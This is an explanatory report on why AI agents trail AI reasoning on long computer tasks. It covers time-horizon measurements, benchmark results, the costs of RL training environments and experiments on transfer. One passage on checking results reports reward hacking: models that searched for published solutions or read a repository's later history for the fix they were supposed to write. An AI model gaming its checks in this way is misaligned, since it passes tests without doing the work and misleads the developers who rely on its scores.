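# Why AI Agents Lag Behind AI Reasoning: Too Little Training or a Missing Capability?

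## The shortfall in agent performance and two explanations for it

An AI agent is a language model that pursues a goal by taking actions, receiving the results and choosing what to do next. By late 2026, the best of these models could answer extremely hard questions. *GPT-6 Astra*, OpenAI's September 2026 announcement of its flagship model, lists a score of 98% on FrontierMath Tier 4, a set of research-level mathematics problems. Yet models of the same generation still usually failed to finish office tasks that take a competent person an hour or two. Some researchers attribute this to too little training on such tasks, while others think the models lack an ability that the work requires.

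### How an agent works

A model receives the full text of a mathematics question at the start, and nothing outside that text changes while it works. It produces a chain of reasoning and an answer, and a checker compares the answer with the correct one.

*OSWorld 2.0* (2026), a benchmark of long computer tasks from the research group XLANG Lab, includes a task that asks the agent, in a single sentence, to help submit a reimbursement claim. The agent has to find most of the information it needs elsewhere. The account codes are in a policy document, the amounts are scattered over emailed receipts, e-tickets and bank charges, and the employee's personal details are in an earlier report. While the agent works, a new email arrives that changes the claim. The evidence also contains an inconsistency that only the user can clear up.

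To do this job, the model needs software around it called a harness. The harness sends the model the request and a list of tools, such as clicking, typing and running commands. The model outputs an action, such as opening the inbox. The harness carries it out, adds a screenshot to the record and sends the record back to the model, which outputs the next action. This repeats until the model marks the claim as finished or the harness reaches a step limit.

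The model's only information about the task is in its context window, the text and images it can take in at one time. If an upload rule from step 10 is no longer in the window at step 200, the model cannot use it unless the harness restores it. When a long job overfills the window, many harnesses replace the older record with a summary, a process called compaction. The weights, the numbers set in training that determine the model's behaviour, do not change while the agent works. A clerk who has filed ten claims files the eleventh faster, but an agent starts its eleventh with the same weights it had for the first, plus any notes the harness has saved.

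In *The Horizon Gap*, a survey of 1,547 papers on long agent tasks, Chen, Wang and Qu (2026) warn against conflating the number of steps in a task, the size of the context window and memory that lasts across sessions. These vary independently. A claim that takes 300 steps to process can fit in a small window if the harness summarises well, and a model with a huge window remembers nothing about last month's claim if every session starts blank.

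### The time horizon

Agents are usually measured by their time horizon. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, which the AI-testing organisation updates as it measures new models, defines this as the length of task, in human expert time, at which an agent should succeed with a given probability, usually 50%. If an expert needs an hour for a task, it counts as a one-hour task however fast the agent works. A thousand separate one-hour mathematics problems do not count as a thousand-hour task, because a thousand people could split them. By a long task, METR means a job like debugging a complex system, where each fix exposes a problem that can be understood only by remembering the earlier fixes.

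METR times skilled people on its tasks, runs each agent on them several times and fits a curve. In its simplest form the curve is

$$P(\text{success}) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{\beta \log_2 (t/h)}}$$

where *t* is the human time for the task, *h* is the agent's 50% horizon and *β* sets how steeply success falls as tasks get longer. On METR's software tasks *β* averages about 0.6, so each doubling of length multiplies the odds of failure by about 1.8. An agent with a one-hour horizon should then complete about 35% of two-hour tasks and 23% of four-hour tasks.

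A 50% horizon is a generous standard for expense claims, because an employer needs more than half of them to be correct. Soon after METR introduced the measure in March 2025, Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI progress, pointed out that the best model's horizon fell from about an hour to about 15 minutes when the required success rate rose from 50% to 80%. Extrapolating the curve to 99% gives a horizon of less than a minute, though METR does not have enough data to measure reliability that high.

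### Where the lag was in 2025

METR's tasks are mostly software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity, so in July 2025 it checked whether its results held in other domains. *How Does Time Horizon Vary Across Domains?* fits the same kind of curve to nine existing benchmarks, using public scores and estimates of how long the tasks take people. Where a benchmark published results by difficulty level, METR fitted both the horizon and the slope. Where only an overall score existed, it assumed a slope of 0.6 and solved for the horizon that would produce that score.

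Mathematics contests, graduate-level science questions, competitive programming and METR's own software tasks all had time horizons of roughly 50 to 200 minutes, doubling every two to six months. Computer use, which means operating a desktop or a website as a person would, had horizons 40 to 100 times shorter, growing at about the same rate. METR summed this up as a lag of about two years. A factor of 50 is between five and six doublings, which take about two years at roughly four months each.

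The lag in 2025 did not cover all agent work. METR's software tasks are agent tasks, in which a model writes code, runs it and reacts to the errors in a loop, and they fell in the middle of the range, alongside the question-and-answer tests. Part of the trouble with computer use was misplaced clicks, which were involved in more than 75% of a sample of 550 failures on OSWorld, the main desktop benchmark of the time. Misplaced clicks cannot fully explain the lag, since agents also lagged on WebArena, a set of web tasks that supplies the page's underlying structure, either with a picture or instead of one.

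These numbers are somewhat uncertain. METR had only overall scores for OSWorld and took the human times from the lengths of recorded demonstrations. For some of the mathematics and programming problems, the human times came from the author's own attempts. When METR used only overall scores for its software tasks, the estimate changed by less than a factor of two, so a gap of 40 to 100 times is probably real. The growth rate for computer use is less certain, and METR wrote that it did not know whether domains with short horizons would catch up or stagnate.

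### The position in late 2026

Agents have caught up with people on short desktop tasks. The original OSWorld has 369 tasks with a median human time of about two minutes, and people complete about 72% of them. The best system completed 42.5% in spring 2025. Digitalic's *GPT-5.4 supera l'uomo nei task desktop* reported 75% for OpenAI's GPT-5.4 in March 2026 on a corrected version called OSWorld-Verified, and Yutori's *OSWorld-Verified Leaderboard* (2026) listed Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 at 86% in August. These scores somewhat overstate agents' skill at using a desktop. According to Digitalic, Epoch AI found that about 15% of the tasks need only a command line and another 30% allow shortcuts through scripts. Dong's *OSWorld-Pro* (2026) scored progress through more than 2,800 subgoals instead of final results. Claude Opus 5 reached 75.7% by that measure, compared with 83.4% on OSWorld, and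 click errors were still among the failures.

Software horizons have meanwhile grown too long for METR's tests. When METR added Claude Mythos Preview to its chart in May 2026, it also warned that measurements above 16 hours are unreliable with its current tasks.

Agents still do badly on long computer tasks. *OSWorld 2.0* contains 108 tasks that take a skilled person a median of 1.6 hours, about 48 times the median for the original OSWorld. Two people worked through each task from start to finish before it was included. XLANG Lab scores the final state against an average of 27 checkpoints per task. In the June 2026 paper, the best model, Claude Opus 4.8, completed 20.6% of tasks, meaning it passed every checkpoint, and scored 54.8% when given partial credit for each checkpoint passed. GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7 completed 20–24% of the tasks that take people under 45 minutes, but no model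 in the breakdown completed any that take longer than 163 minutes.

Newer models score higher. The table draws on Steel.dev, which compiles published results, and on Anthropic's benchmark figures, which the software company Vellum reproduces. The rows after the first two use a revised release of the tasks from August 2026.

| Model | Who ran the test | Tasks fully completed | Partial credit |
|---|---|---|---|
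| GPT-5.5 | XLANG Lab | 13.0% | 49.5% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | XLANG Lab | 20.6% | 54.8% |
| Claude Opus 5 | Snorkel AI, a co-author of the benchmark | 31.4% | 68.3% |
| Muse Spark 1.3 | Meta | 32.0% | 66.9% |
| Claude Opus 5 | Anthropic | 39.6% | 75.4% |
| Claude Fable 5.1 | Anthropic | 41.7% | 77.9% |
| GPT-6 Astra | OpenAI | not published | 72.6% (offline tasks only) |

Claude Opus 5 appears twice, eight points apart on strict completion, so much of the difference between rows comes from the set-up. Anthropic states that it modified tasks and grading for its Fable 5.1 run. The safest reading is that strict completion rose from about 20% to between 30% and 40% within a few months. TecAdmin's *November 2026 AI Models* (2026) quotes a later and much higher score from Anthropic, 89.3% for Claude Fable 5.2 on OSWorld 2.1, a newer version of the test, but doesn't specify the scoring rule. Under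 strict scoring, that would mean the shortfall on this benchmark had nearly disappeared, but partial credit seems likelier, given the previous model's score of 77.9%.

Agents' weakness is no longer limited to graphical software. Agents' Last Exam also tests professional work with code, files and web access, and Steelman Labs' *Computer use is far from solved* (2026) reported a best result of 26.2% on it in July. In 2025 the shortfall depended on the interface, but by late 2026 it depended on the length of the job and how much information the agent had to find and keep up to date.

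### The training-gap explanation

On this view, agents do poorly because they have had little training on agent tasks, and more of it will soon close the shortfall. Models became good at mathematics once laboratories could train them on many problems with checkable answers. Realistic workplaces for agents to practise in take longer and cost more to build, so training on agent tasks started later. Software supports this view, because programs come with automatic tests, laboratories trained models heavily on them, and software agents kept pace with question-answering. If that is right, the errors in the expense claim are habits that training can remove. An agent that skips the final review or never checks the inbox again will lose reward until it stops making those mistakes. Sholto Douglas and Trenton Bricken of Anthropic argued publicly for a version of this view in 2025, and METR comes close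 to it in expecting exponential growth to continue even in lagging domains.

The shortfall should then close as fast as agent training grows, and METR's figures allow a crude check. By those figures, the computer-use horizon was about two minutes in March 2025. Doubling every four months would bring it to about 27 minutes by June 2026 and 45 minutes by September. If every OSWorld 2.0 task had the median length and METR's software slope applied, 20.6% completion would correspond to a horizon of about 20 minutes and 32% to about 40. These estimates are close to the trend, but both assumptions are rough, so the agreement could be partly luck.

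### The missing-capability explanation

The opposing view is that models lack an ability that scaling short-answer reasoning will not produce. A mathematics problem states fixed conditions, whereas the expense claim requires an accurate record of a situation that keeps changing. A good clerk also learns from each claim how the employer likes things done. A model with frozen weights and a limited context window has no obvious way to do this, however well it reasons. The essayist and interviewer Dwarkesh Patel has argued since 2025 that this failure to learn on the job is the main obstacle to useful agents. Steelman Labs, a company working on computer use, calls larger models and more tokens a "dead end" for that work.

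XLANG Lab's results are the strongest quantitative evidence for the missing-capability explanation. Agents handled individual clicks and commands well, but scored lowest on tasks that required them to recover unstated facts, track many items, reconcile conflicting records or notice changes. GPT-5.5 completed about 13% of tasks whether it had 150, 300 or 500 steps. XLANG Lab concluded that progress depends less on more steps or larger models than on agents that can keep track of the whole task and correct their own mistakes. However, the GPT-5.5 result only shows that extra steps did not help an already trained model, so different training might still have improved its performance.

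If the missing-capability explanation is correct, scores should keep rising on short tasks and on tasks that resemble the training set, while long and unfamiliar tasks stay hard until someone finds a new method. We can't predict when someone will find one by extending a trend line.

The two views can overlap more than their advocates tend to acknowledge. Someone can accept that training on short-answer reasoning will never teach an agent to keep track of a changing expense claim, and still expect that training on thousands of simulated claims will. The advocates disagree more sharply about whether practice on agent tasks can supply the missing ability or whether that requires a different kind of memory or learning.

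### Mixed positions

Some of the shortfall may come from the harness rather than from the model or its training. Chen and colleagues report that the harness often limits the length of task an agent can finish, and they list separating the model's contribution from the harness's among the field's open measurement problems. In a small example from XLANG Lab's own runs, letting Claude Opus 4.7 send several actions at once raised its strict completion rate from 13.9% to 18.2%, with no change to its weights.

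Epoch AI adds that missing information would hold back even a very capable agent. Models can already write a decent email, but to answer a job offer for someone, a model needs to know whether that person wants the job and when they are free, and often nobody has written that down.

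## Why agent tasks are harder to train on than questions

The training-gap explanation rests partly on the claim that laboratories gave models less practice on agent tasks because that practice is harder and more expensive to supply. This practice is reinforcement learning (RL), in which a model attempts tasks and an algorithm adjusts the model's weights to make high-scoring attempts more likely. The steps are the same for a mathematics problem and an expense claim, but almost all of them cost more for the expense claim.

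### Training on a mathematics problem

The Chinese company Z.ai describes a typical version in *GLM-5* (2026), its technical report on the model of that name. Z.ai first chose problems that its previous model rarely or never solved but stronger models could. The new model then made 32 separate attempts, or rollouts, at each problem. An automatic judge gave each correct attempt a reward of 1 and each wrong attempt 0.

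The algorithm, known as GRPO, then compares the attempts with each other. Attempt *i*, with reward *R<sub>i</sub>*, gets an advantage of

$$A_i = \frac{R_i - \text{mean}(R_1,\dots,R_{32})}{\text{std}(R_1,\dots,R_{32})}$$

Suppose 8 of the 32 attempts succeed. The mean reward is 0.25 and the standard deviation about 0.43, so each success gets an advantage of about +1.7 and each failure about −0.6. The weight update makes the text of successful attempts more likely and the text of failed attempts less likely, in proportion to their advantages. If all 32 attempts fail or all 32 succeed, every advantage is zero and the model learns nothing from the problem.

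Training a model on questions takes very little besides computing power. Each question is a few lines of text, the answer is easy to check, and the model's attempts don't affect anything else.

### Training on a long task

To practise filing expense claims, an agent needs a mailbox with receipts in it, a policy document, a claims website that accepts uploads and a stand-in for the user. Together these make up a training environment. Meituan's *LongCat-Flash-Thinking-2601 Technical Report* (2026) lists a model that already shows some of the right behaviour and a good set of tasks as requirements for all RL, and adds the environment as a further requirement for agents.

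Every attempt at an agent task needs its own private copy of the environment, because a file that the agent deletes at step 20 must still be missing at step 200. *DeepSeek Elastic Compute (DSec)* (Huang, Tang and colleagues, 2026) describes the system that the Chinese laboratory DeepSeek built to provide these copies. One job can request up to 32,000 isolated copies, called sandboxes, and one cluster of nearly 160 machines serves about 3 million a day. Running copies of ordinary software takes fairly little computing power, because a sandbox's processor is mostly idle while the model generates its next action. Providing a variety of environments is harder, because each task may need its own code, software versions, services and tests, many of which are of little use for any other task.

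Results are also harder to check. A mathematics answer can be compared with the correct one, but a check on the expense claim that looks only at the total would reward an agent that attached the wrong receipts. For Epoch AI's newsletter, Chris Barber and JS Denain interviewed 18 people at laboratories and environment companies, who consistently named reward hacking, meaning getting a high score without really solving the task, as a top concern. Barber and Denain heard of models that searched for a published solution, or looked in a code repository's later history for the fix they were supposed to write. Builders go through many rounds of repairs to close such loopholes. Even without cheating, a program can pass all its tests and still be poorly designed. Any flaw in the check affects training directly, because the update reinforces whatever scored well.

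Computing costs rise with the length of each attempt. *From Reasoning to Agentic* (Zhang, 2026), a survey of how RL for language models assigns credit and blame, reports that DeepSeek-R1 averaged about 23,000 tokens on a hard mathematics contest, while agents in one software set-up averaged about 64 turns and 131,000 tokens. *Cheap RL tasks will waste compute* (Erdil, Barnett and Besiroglu, 2025), from Mechanize, a company that sells training environments, assumes 64 attempts of 500,000 tokens at $15 per million tokens. That comes to $480 per task, or $2,400 if the task is used in five training runs. The token price is what customers paid for Grok 4, so it measures the revenue a laboratory gives up rather than its electricity and hardware costs. Estimates vary a lot, and in a discussion on the blog of Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, one commenter called a figure of $10 to $1,000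 per hard software task too low by one or two orders of magnitude.

Long attempts also finish at very different times. If the training system waits for the slowest, expensive processors sit idle, so Z.ai lets attempts and weight updates run in parallel. Some attempts then come from a slightly older version of the model than the one they are used to train. Language-model RL works poorly with such mismatches, so Z.ai had to add a correction that limits their effect on the update.

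The last difficulty is working out which action caused the result. GRPO gives every token in an attempt the same advantage. Zhang points out that in a long agent attempt, a wrong tool call at turn 3 gets the same penalty as dozens of correct actions after it. If the agent misreads the upload rule at step 10 and then handles every receipt perfectly, the update makes that careful handling less likely too. A lucky guess in a successful attempt gets the same boost as the sensible steps around it. These errors average out over enough attempts, but each attempt at a long task takes a lot of compute.

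One remedy is to go back to step 10, try a different action and compare the outcomes. Zhang shows that this requires restoring the whole environment, not just the conversation text, because with the text alone it can be impossible to tell even whether an action helped or hurt. Other methods estimate credit for each turn. *TRACE* (2026) adds turn-level rewards to the final one, so that an agent can learn from partial progress in a failed attempt. *Granularity-Adaptive Credit Assignment for Long-Horizon LLM Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2026) mixes credit for the whole attempt with credit for each step, and reports the best average results among the methods it compared. Those tests used small models on simulated household chores and shopping, which are very different from a multi-hour office job.

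The blog post *Post-Training for Reasoning Is Not Post-Training for Agents* argues more broadly that researchers test most new training methods on mathematics, and that these methods may fail over long tasks, where small errors accumulate. Its author admits having run too few experiments to be sure. For credit assignment, at least, the criticism looks out of date, because 31 of the 56 core methods in Zhang's survey address agents or a mixture of agents and reasoning.

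### What ordinary text leaves out

RL starts from a model pretrained to predict the next token across a huge body of text. That text contains many mathematics problems with worked solutions, because textbooks and forums publish them, but few records of someone filing an expense claim. The finished form is usually private, and hardly anyone writes down the clicks, the mistakes and the moment they noticed that a receipt was missing. In an earlier essay on the Dwarkesh Podcast site, Patel notes that even text that explains how to do a task lacks the train of thought that shows how to correct mistakes along the way.

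Software is a partial exception because public repositories preserve both the report of a problem and the change that fixed it. Z.ai collected about 10 million such pairs, some 160 billion tokens, for GLM-5. These pairs mainly show the beginning and end of the work, with little of the debugging in between. Z.ai also included artificially generated records of agents at work. Developers call this stage mid-training, in which the model continues to learn by predicting the next token, but on material that resembles the behaviour they want.

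Mid-training matters because RL can only reinforce successes that occur. Several of Barber and Denain's interviewees wanted tasks that the model already solves at least 2–3% of the time, or at least once in 64 or 128 attempts. At a 1% success rate, there is a 53% chance that all 64 attempts in a group fail. A pass/fail check then gives every attempt the same score, so the algorithm has nothing to compare.

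### How little a pass or a fail conveys

The amount of information in a result depends on how uncertain the result was beforehand. Patel's earlier essay uses the standard formula for a yes-or-no outcome with success probability *p*:

$$H(p) = -p\log_2 p - (1-p)\log_2(1-p)$$

The information from an attempt's result is measured in bits, and a fair coin toss gives one bit. When the probability of success *p* is 0.5, the result also gives one bit. When *p* is 0.01, it gives about 0.08 bits on average, because failure was almost certain beforehand.

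The table shows the most information that pass/fail results could provide per million tokens the model generates. It is an illustration and does not describe any laboratory's actual training.

| Success rate | Bits per attempt | Bits per million tokens, 10,000-token attempts | Bits per million tokens, million-token attempts |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 0.08 | 8 | 0.08 |
| 10% | 0.47 | 47 | 0.47 |
| 50% | 1 | 100 | 1 |

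A hard problem with short attempts yields about a hundred times as much information per token as an equally hard task with long attempts. In *The Extreme Inefficiency of RL for Frontier Models* (Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative, 2025), the Oxford philosopher Toby Ord estimated that each token offers about 3 bits for most of pretraining, or about 3 million bits per million tokens. Long agent tasks would then offer about a millionth as much information for the same computation.

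Ord cautioned that these figures are upper limits on what a model could learn, that a model may learn much less, and that some information is far more useful than other information. Partial credit would raise the limit. If a task had 27 independent checkpoints, about the average in OSWorld 2.0, each attempt could convey up to 27 bits, but that is still tiny compared with pretraining.

Beren Millidge, chief technology officer of the AI company Zyphra, initially accepted this kind of reasoning but later came to think it misses something. In *How Can LLM RL Work Despite Information Theoretic Inefficiency* (2026), he points out that RL often improves a model noticeably within ten update steps, which pretraining almost never does. Training a model to imitate its own successful attempts provides a signal on every token, so by a simple count of bits this method should easily beat RL, but in practice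 it does worse. His explanation is that most of the bits in pretraining concern details irrelevant to success at the task, whereas the single bit from RL concerns only success.

Millidge's reply explains why agent training works at all, but long tasks are still hard to train on. He agrees that RL can move a model only a short way from where it starts, which is why he thinks mid-training has become so important. The count of bits is a poor guide to how much agent training can achieve, but it is more useful for explaining why laboratories try to keep success rates high and attempts short.

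### Patel's argument about repeatability

In *The next big breakthrough will be AIs learning on the job*, a 2026 essay for the Dwarkesh Podcast, Patel asks why computer use has improved more slowly than coding when its results are just as easy to check. For example, it is easy to check whether the right item arrived from an online shop.

His answer is that a domain has to be "grindable" as well as checkable, meaning that many agents must be able to attempt the same task at once, in identical copies that reset exactly. Code meets this condition because a laboratory can put a thousand agents to work on a thousand copies of one repository. The laboratory can't send a thousand agents through the same checkout on Amazon, because Amazon would detect them and shut them out. Barber and Denain report that Amazon has blocked most AI agents from its site and sued Perplexity over its shopping agent.

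Patel thinks models need so many attempts because they learn very little from each one. Laboratories can provide these attempts for computer use by building clones of Gmail, Slack and other common applications, but this takes a lot of labour. He expects rapid progress once AI systems can write accurate clones themselves. He accepts that repeatability is only part of the explanation, since pretraining includes less good visual data and an hour of video takes up about a million tokens.

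In METR's 2025 comparison, computer use was far behind other domains but seemed to improve about as fast, which suggests a late start more than slow learning. A shortage of copies to practise on could also cause a late start, so it could still explain the lag, though the argument for it is weaker.

Patel's larger point is that some work can't be copied. Starting a business, winning a court case or helping a candidate win an election happens once, in the real world, and may take years to produce a result. Nobody can rerun an election a thousand times with one decision changed. Patel argues that a model has to learn such work from a small amount of messy experience, so he proposes ways for models to learn after deployment. His argument therefore supports the training-gap explanation for office software and the missing-capability explanation for much other work.

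According to Patel, the laboratories are betting that training on millions of checkable tasks across thousands of environments will produce a general ability to plan, recover from mistakes and learn quickly within a session, and that this ability will carry over to work no environment covers. If practice on short tasks also prepared models for long ones, laboratories could avoid most of the costs described above. Patel doubts that it does, citing a remark by Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, that models may perform worse on contexts longer than those they trained on. Patel concedes that he may be reading too much into the remark.

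### What environments cost and how many there are

Barber and Denain describe a largely private market, but their interviews give a range of prices. Most tasks cost $200 to $2,000, and a few very complex software tasks cost about $20,000. A simple copy of a website costs around $20,000, while one interviewee put a faithful copy of a product like Slack at about $300,000. One copy can support hundreds of tasks, which spreads the cost. A coding environment is cheap to set up, so it often holds a single task. Exclusive rights cost four or five times as much as shared ones.

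The best-known figure for spending on environments is from September 2025, when The Information reported that Anthropic had discussed spending over $1 billion on them in the following year. No confirmed total has replaced it. For comparison, Barber and Denain cite a projection of about $19 billion for OpenAI's research computing in 2026. Environments are still a small share of spending, so money alone probably doesn't limit their number.

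RL training also appears to be growing rapidly. In *Most AI Training Is Moving To Reinforcement Learning, Scale AI Says* (Kantrowitz, 2026), Chetan Rane, an executive at the data company Scale AI, says that more than half of its training work involved RL in February, up from probably less than a quarter six months earlier. Bespoke Labs, which builds environments, raised $40 million in July from two venture firms and from insiders at Anthropic, OpenAI and Meta (Dina, 2026, *Bespoke Labs raises $40M to train reliable AI agents*).

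Published counts of environments are small compared with the roughly 600,000 mathematics problems that DeepSeek-R1 trained on. Z.ai reports more than 10,000 environments built from real software work, plus others for command-line and search tasks. *EnvSched* (2026) lists research collections of 85, 191 and 1,000 environments, and the collection of 191 supports about 7,000 scenarios.

Barber and Denain's interviewees said the main obstacle to growth was quality control. Finding experts is fairly easy, but it is hard to check that contractors have built sound tasks and have not just handed the work to a language model. One laboratory researcher said many of the website clones on offer are too buggy to be useful. SemiAnalysis, a chip and AI research firm, says laboratories outsource much of the website cloning because it is slow, routine engineering.

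Automation lowers the cost but creates other problems. A language model can simulate the environment by making up the replies of a website or database, but *ToolVerse* (2026) notes that such simulations are inconsistent and manage persistent state badly, which is a serious flaw when the goal is to teach an agent to keep track of changes. Programs can also generate real, working environments, but *Learning to Act under Noise* (2026) finds that these tend to be tidier than the conditions agents meet in use. In *AI researchers debate how close we are to recursive self-improvement* (Patel, 2026), Millidge says a lasting gap between training environments and real work is one way AI progress could disappoint, but he thinks it unlikely.

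### Mechanize's case for scale

In *The upcoming GPT-3 moment for RL*, Mechanize's founders Barnett, Besiroglu and Erdil (2025) argue that agents generalise badly because their training has been too narrow. They compare current RL to language models before GPT-3, which developers adapted to one task at a time. GPT-3 was trained on so much varied text that it could pick up new tasks from a few examples. They expect RL on thousands of varied environments to do the same for agents.

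They also estimate how much experience this would take, measured by the time people would need for the same tasks. At five minutes each, DeepSeek-R1's 600,000 problems amount to about six years of non-stop work. Its RL stage used about 6 × 10<sup>23</sup> computing operations. A large pretraining run uses about 6 × 10<sup>26</sup>, a thousand times as many, so matching it with RL would take about 6,000 years of tasks. The founders round this up to 10,000 years and say that only the order of magnitude is reliable. They attribute roughly the same amount of work to building Windows Server 2008 or the game GTA V.

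This calculation estimates how much task time would use up a pretraining-sized budget. The founders rely on the analogy with GPT-3, not on this calculation, to argue that agents would start to generalise at that point. Buying so much experience at current prices would also be difficult. A billion dollars would buy 500,000 tasks at $2,000 each or 5 million at $200 each, not counting the cost of environments. To add up to 10,000 years of non-stop work, each task would have to represent about 175 hours of human effort at the higher price or 18 hours at the lower one.

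Mechanize proposes replication training as a way around this. The agent receives a detailed specification of an existing program and has to write a new one that behaves identically. The grader compares the two programs' behaviour, so nobody has to decide what a good solution looks like. There are many programs to replicate because so much software already exists. A long replication task would also give the agent practice in following detailed instructions, noticing earlier mistakes and maintaining quality over work that would take a human months. Those are close to the abilities that agents lack on long computer tasks.

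The founders acknowledge that good tests still take a lot of engineering and that programmers rarely have to copy a program exactly. The specification also defines in advance what the agent should build, while the expense claim is hard largely because the request leaves so much out. The founders doubt that replication training would make agents good at management or at planning outside software, and describe it as a bridge to some later method. Xiaomi's *MiMo-V2-Flash Technical Report* (2026) offers some support for the broader hope, reporting that RL on coding tasks also improved other agent tasks, mathematics and general reasoning.

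The Decoder's *Mechanize is building digital offices to train AI agents* reports that Mechanize's core business is selling training environments, so the company profits if laboratories decide they need more and better ones. Its founders nonetheless forecast much slower progress than the training-gap explanation usually implies. Barnett estimated that such environments would take 10 to 20 years to produce agents capable of any computer-based job, and Besiroglu and Erdil estimated 20 to 30.

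## What training on agent tasks has improved, and how far the gains transfer

The number of training environments laboratories need depends on how well skills learned in one environment transfer to others. If practising expense claims on one simulated website helps an agent only with new claims on that website, laboratories will need an environment for every application and every job. If it also helps with other websites and other jobs, a few thousand varied environments might be enough, as Mechanize's founders expect.

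### Five experiments

Since September 2025, several groups have trained models on agent tasks and published scores from before and after the training. *AgentGym-RL* (Xi, Huang and colleagues, 2025) used RL to train a small model in five simulated environments: copied websites, a search engine, a crafting game, a grid world and a science laboratory. *WebGym* (Bai, Taymanov and colleagues, 2026) used RL to train a model that works from screenshots, with almost 300,000 tasks on real websites.

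Two groups relied mainly on imitation, in which a stronger model does the tasks and a weaker one learns to predict its actions. Researchers built twelve simulated applications for Microsoft's *Echoverse*. Ten stood in for products such as email, banking and health records, and two gave practice with a single on-screen control. A model with 9 billion weights learned from GPT-5.4's successful runs. For *OpenThoughts-Agent*, Raoof, Zhuang and colleagues (2026) collected 100,000 runs by Z.ai's GLM-4.7 on software bugs and technical questions from online forums.

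Mehta, Ritchie and colleagues (2026), in *EnterpriseBench CORECRAFT*, used RL to train a much larger model, Z.ai's GLM 4.6, as a customer-support agent for a fictional seller of computer parts. All six work for Surge AI, which sells training data and built the environment, so the company benefits if labs decide realistic environments are worth buying. Raoof and colleagues include people from Bespoke Labs, which builds environments, and The LLM Data Company, though the team released its data publicly.

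The table shows success rates. For Xi and colleagues and for Raoof and colleagues, the figures are simple averages of the published scores.

| Experiment | Starting model and practice | Test | Before | After | Did training cover the test domain? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Xi and colleagues | Qwen2.5-7B, RL in five environments | Tasks in the same five | 28% | 62% | Yes |
| Microsoft | Qwen3.5-9B, imitation in twelve applications | 14 test sets from those applications | 36.5% | 67.1% | Yes, except for two sets with new designs of control |
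| Microsoft | Same | WebVoyager, on live websites | 66.5% | 71.5% | Mostly no |
| Microsoft | Same | Online-Mind2Web, on live websites | 40.5% | 43.4% | Mostly no |
| Mehta and colleagues | GLM 4.6, RL on 1,000 support tasks | 150 new tasks at the same company | 25.4% | 36.8% | Yes |
| Mehta and colleagues | Same | Toolathlon, 108 tasks across 32 applications | 18.8% | 25.6% | No |
| Bai and colleagues | Qwen3-VL-8B, RL on web tasks | 1,167 tasks on other websites | 26.2% | 42.9% | Same kind of task, new websites |
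| Raoof and colleagues | Qwen3-32B, imitation on 100,000 runs | Two software and command-line benchmarks | 18% | 40% | Yes |
| Raoof and colleagues | Same | Five other benchmarks, including health records and finance | 25% | 47% | Mostly no |

Gains from imitation should be interpreted more cautiously than gains from RL. When a small model trained to copy GPT-5.4 nearly matches it, the result shows that a small model can learn those skills, but not how to improve GPT-5.4 itself.

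### New tasks in a familiar application

Every group that tested an agent in the environments where it had practised found large gains. In the simulated science laboratory of Xi and colleagues, where the agent carries out small experiments, success rose from 1.5% to 57%. On their copies of websites, it rose from 9.8% to 26%. They argue that RL works best where the rules are clear and an agent can easily find a successful path by chance. The website scores are rough, since the published percentages are consistent with a test of only about 50 tasks.

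The result from Mehta and colleagues is more informative about strong models, because GLM 4.6 was already capable and received only modest training. One pass through 1,000 tasks took it past Claude Opus 4.5 (33.5%) and level with GPT-5.1 (36.9%) on the same test. An answer passes only if it meets every item on an expert's checklist, as judged by a language model. In one task, the agent had to find orders placed within 30 days after a support ticket. Before training, the model compared the dates inconsistently. Afterwards, it excluded orders placed before the ticket or more than 30 days after it. Agents often fail long computer tasks because they lose track of records like these, and training helped with this at least in the example that Mehta and colleagues chose to show.

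Mehta and colleagues also describe a mistake by GPT-5.2 that training might fix. Asked for all of a product's November orders, the model ran a search that returns at most ten results. It got exactly ten, the oldest from 18 November, and reported them as the full list. They argue that RL suits this kind of mistake because the checklist penalises incomplete answers, but none of the improvements they describe after training involves it.

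After training a model to imitate GPT-5.4's runs, Microsoft trained it further with RL in five of its simulated applications, because a demonstration without mistakes never shows how to recover from one. On 25 new tasks per application, the model's score rose from 58% to a peak of just under 70%. Microsoft's researchers think the model learned what to do from GPT-5.4's runs, and that RL taught it when to stop, recover or give up.

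They also traced many failures to faults in the simulations. In their copy of a discussion forum, agents solved none of one set of 37 tasks at first, but solved 36 after repairs to the interface and faster page loading. In their copy of a chat application, a faulty checker could grade only 34% of tasks, and a repair raised that to 99%. A low score in a training environment can therefore reflect problems with the environment more than the agent's ability.

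### New applications

Bai and colleagues designed their test to measure transfer to unfamiliar websites. Each of the 1,167 test tasks came from a different website, and they removed every task on those websites from the training set. Success on the unfamiliar sites still rose by almost 17 points. That figure is slightly inflated because it is the highest point on the test curve, and a stricter procedure would choose when to stop training without looking at the test. The tasks are also short, averaging about 8 steps for easy ones and 12 for hard ones.

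Training on a wider range of subjects helped. When Bai and colleagues randomly left out half of the subject areas, the peak score was 31.0%, compared with 34.5% for a similar run that included them all. The smaller set still held about 150,000 tasks, and the model had not run out of them, so the lower score is more likely due to the missing subjects than to having fewer tasks.

Microsoft found much smaller gains on two live-website benchmarks, five points on one and three on the other. Its simulated applications mostly involve logging in and changing records, while the benchmarks mostly involve looking things up on public sites. Training helped more when the simulated site was closer to the real one. Training on a simulated code-hosting site raised the score on real GitHub by 4.9 points, compared with 2 points across all the sites in WebVoyager.

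The researchers also trained the model to use a single control, the date picker, which lets a user choose a day from a calendar. They used six basic designs in ten settings for training and held back ten other designs for testing. The success rate rose from 60% to 82.6% on the familiar designs and from 34% to 54% on the unfamiliar ones. Training on either date pickers or nested search filters also improved the model's use of the other.

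Training on more attempts in the same applications eventually stopped improving the model's performance in new applications. Between 6,400 and 20,000 attempts, the model kept improving in Microsoft's simulated applications, but its WebVoyager score barely changed (54.8% to 55.6%) and its Online-Mind2Web score fell from 40.1% to 37.2%. Increasing the number of simulated applications from two to twelve kept raising both its average score in simulation and its WebVoyager score.

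Raoof and colleagues found a similar limit with text-based tasks. Producing more runs of the same tasks stopped improving scores somewhere between 31,600 and 100,000 examples. Rewriting a set of 997 forum questions into more than 21,000 variants kept scores rising, even though the underlying problems were the same. However, a mix of the best sixteen sources of tasks did worse than a mix of the best four, so variety doesn't help if the extra tasks are poor.

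#### Simple simulations and detailed ones

Microsoft also tested whether a simple simulation was enough for training. For two live websites, the recipe site Allrecipes and the AI model library Hugging Face, it trained one copy of the model on short, self-contained tasks and another on tasks in which early actions change what is possible later.

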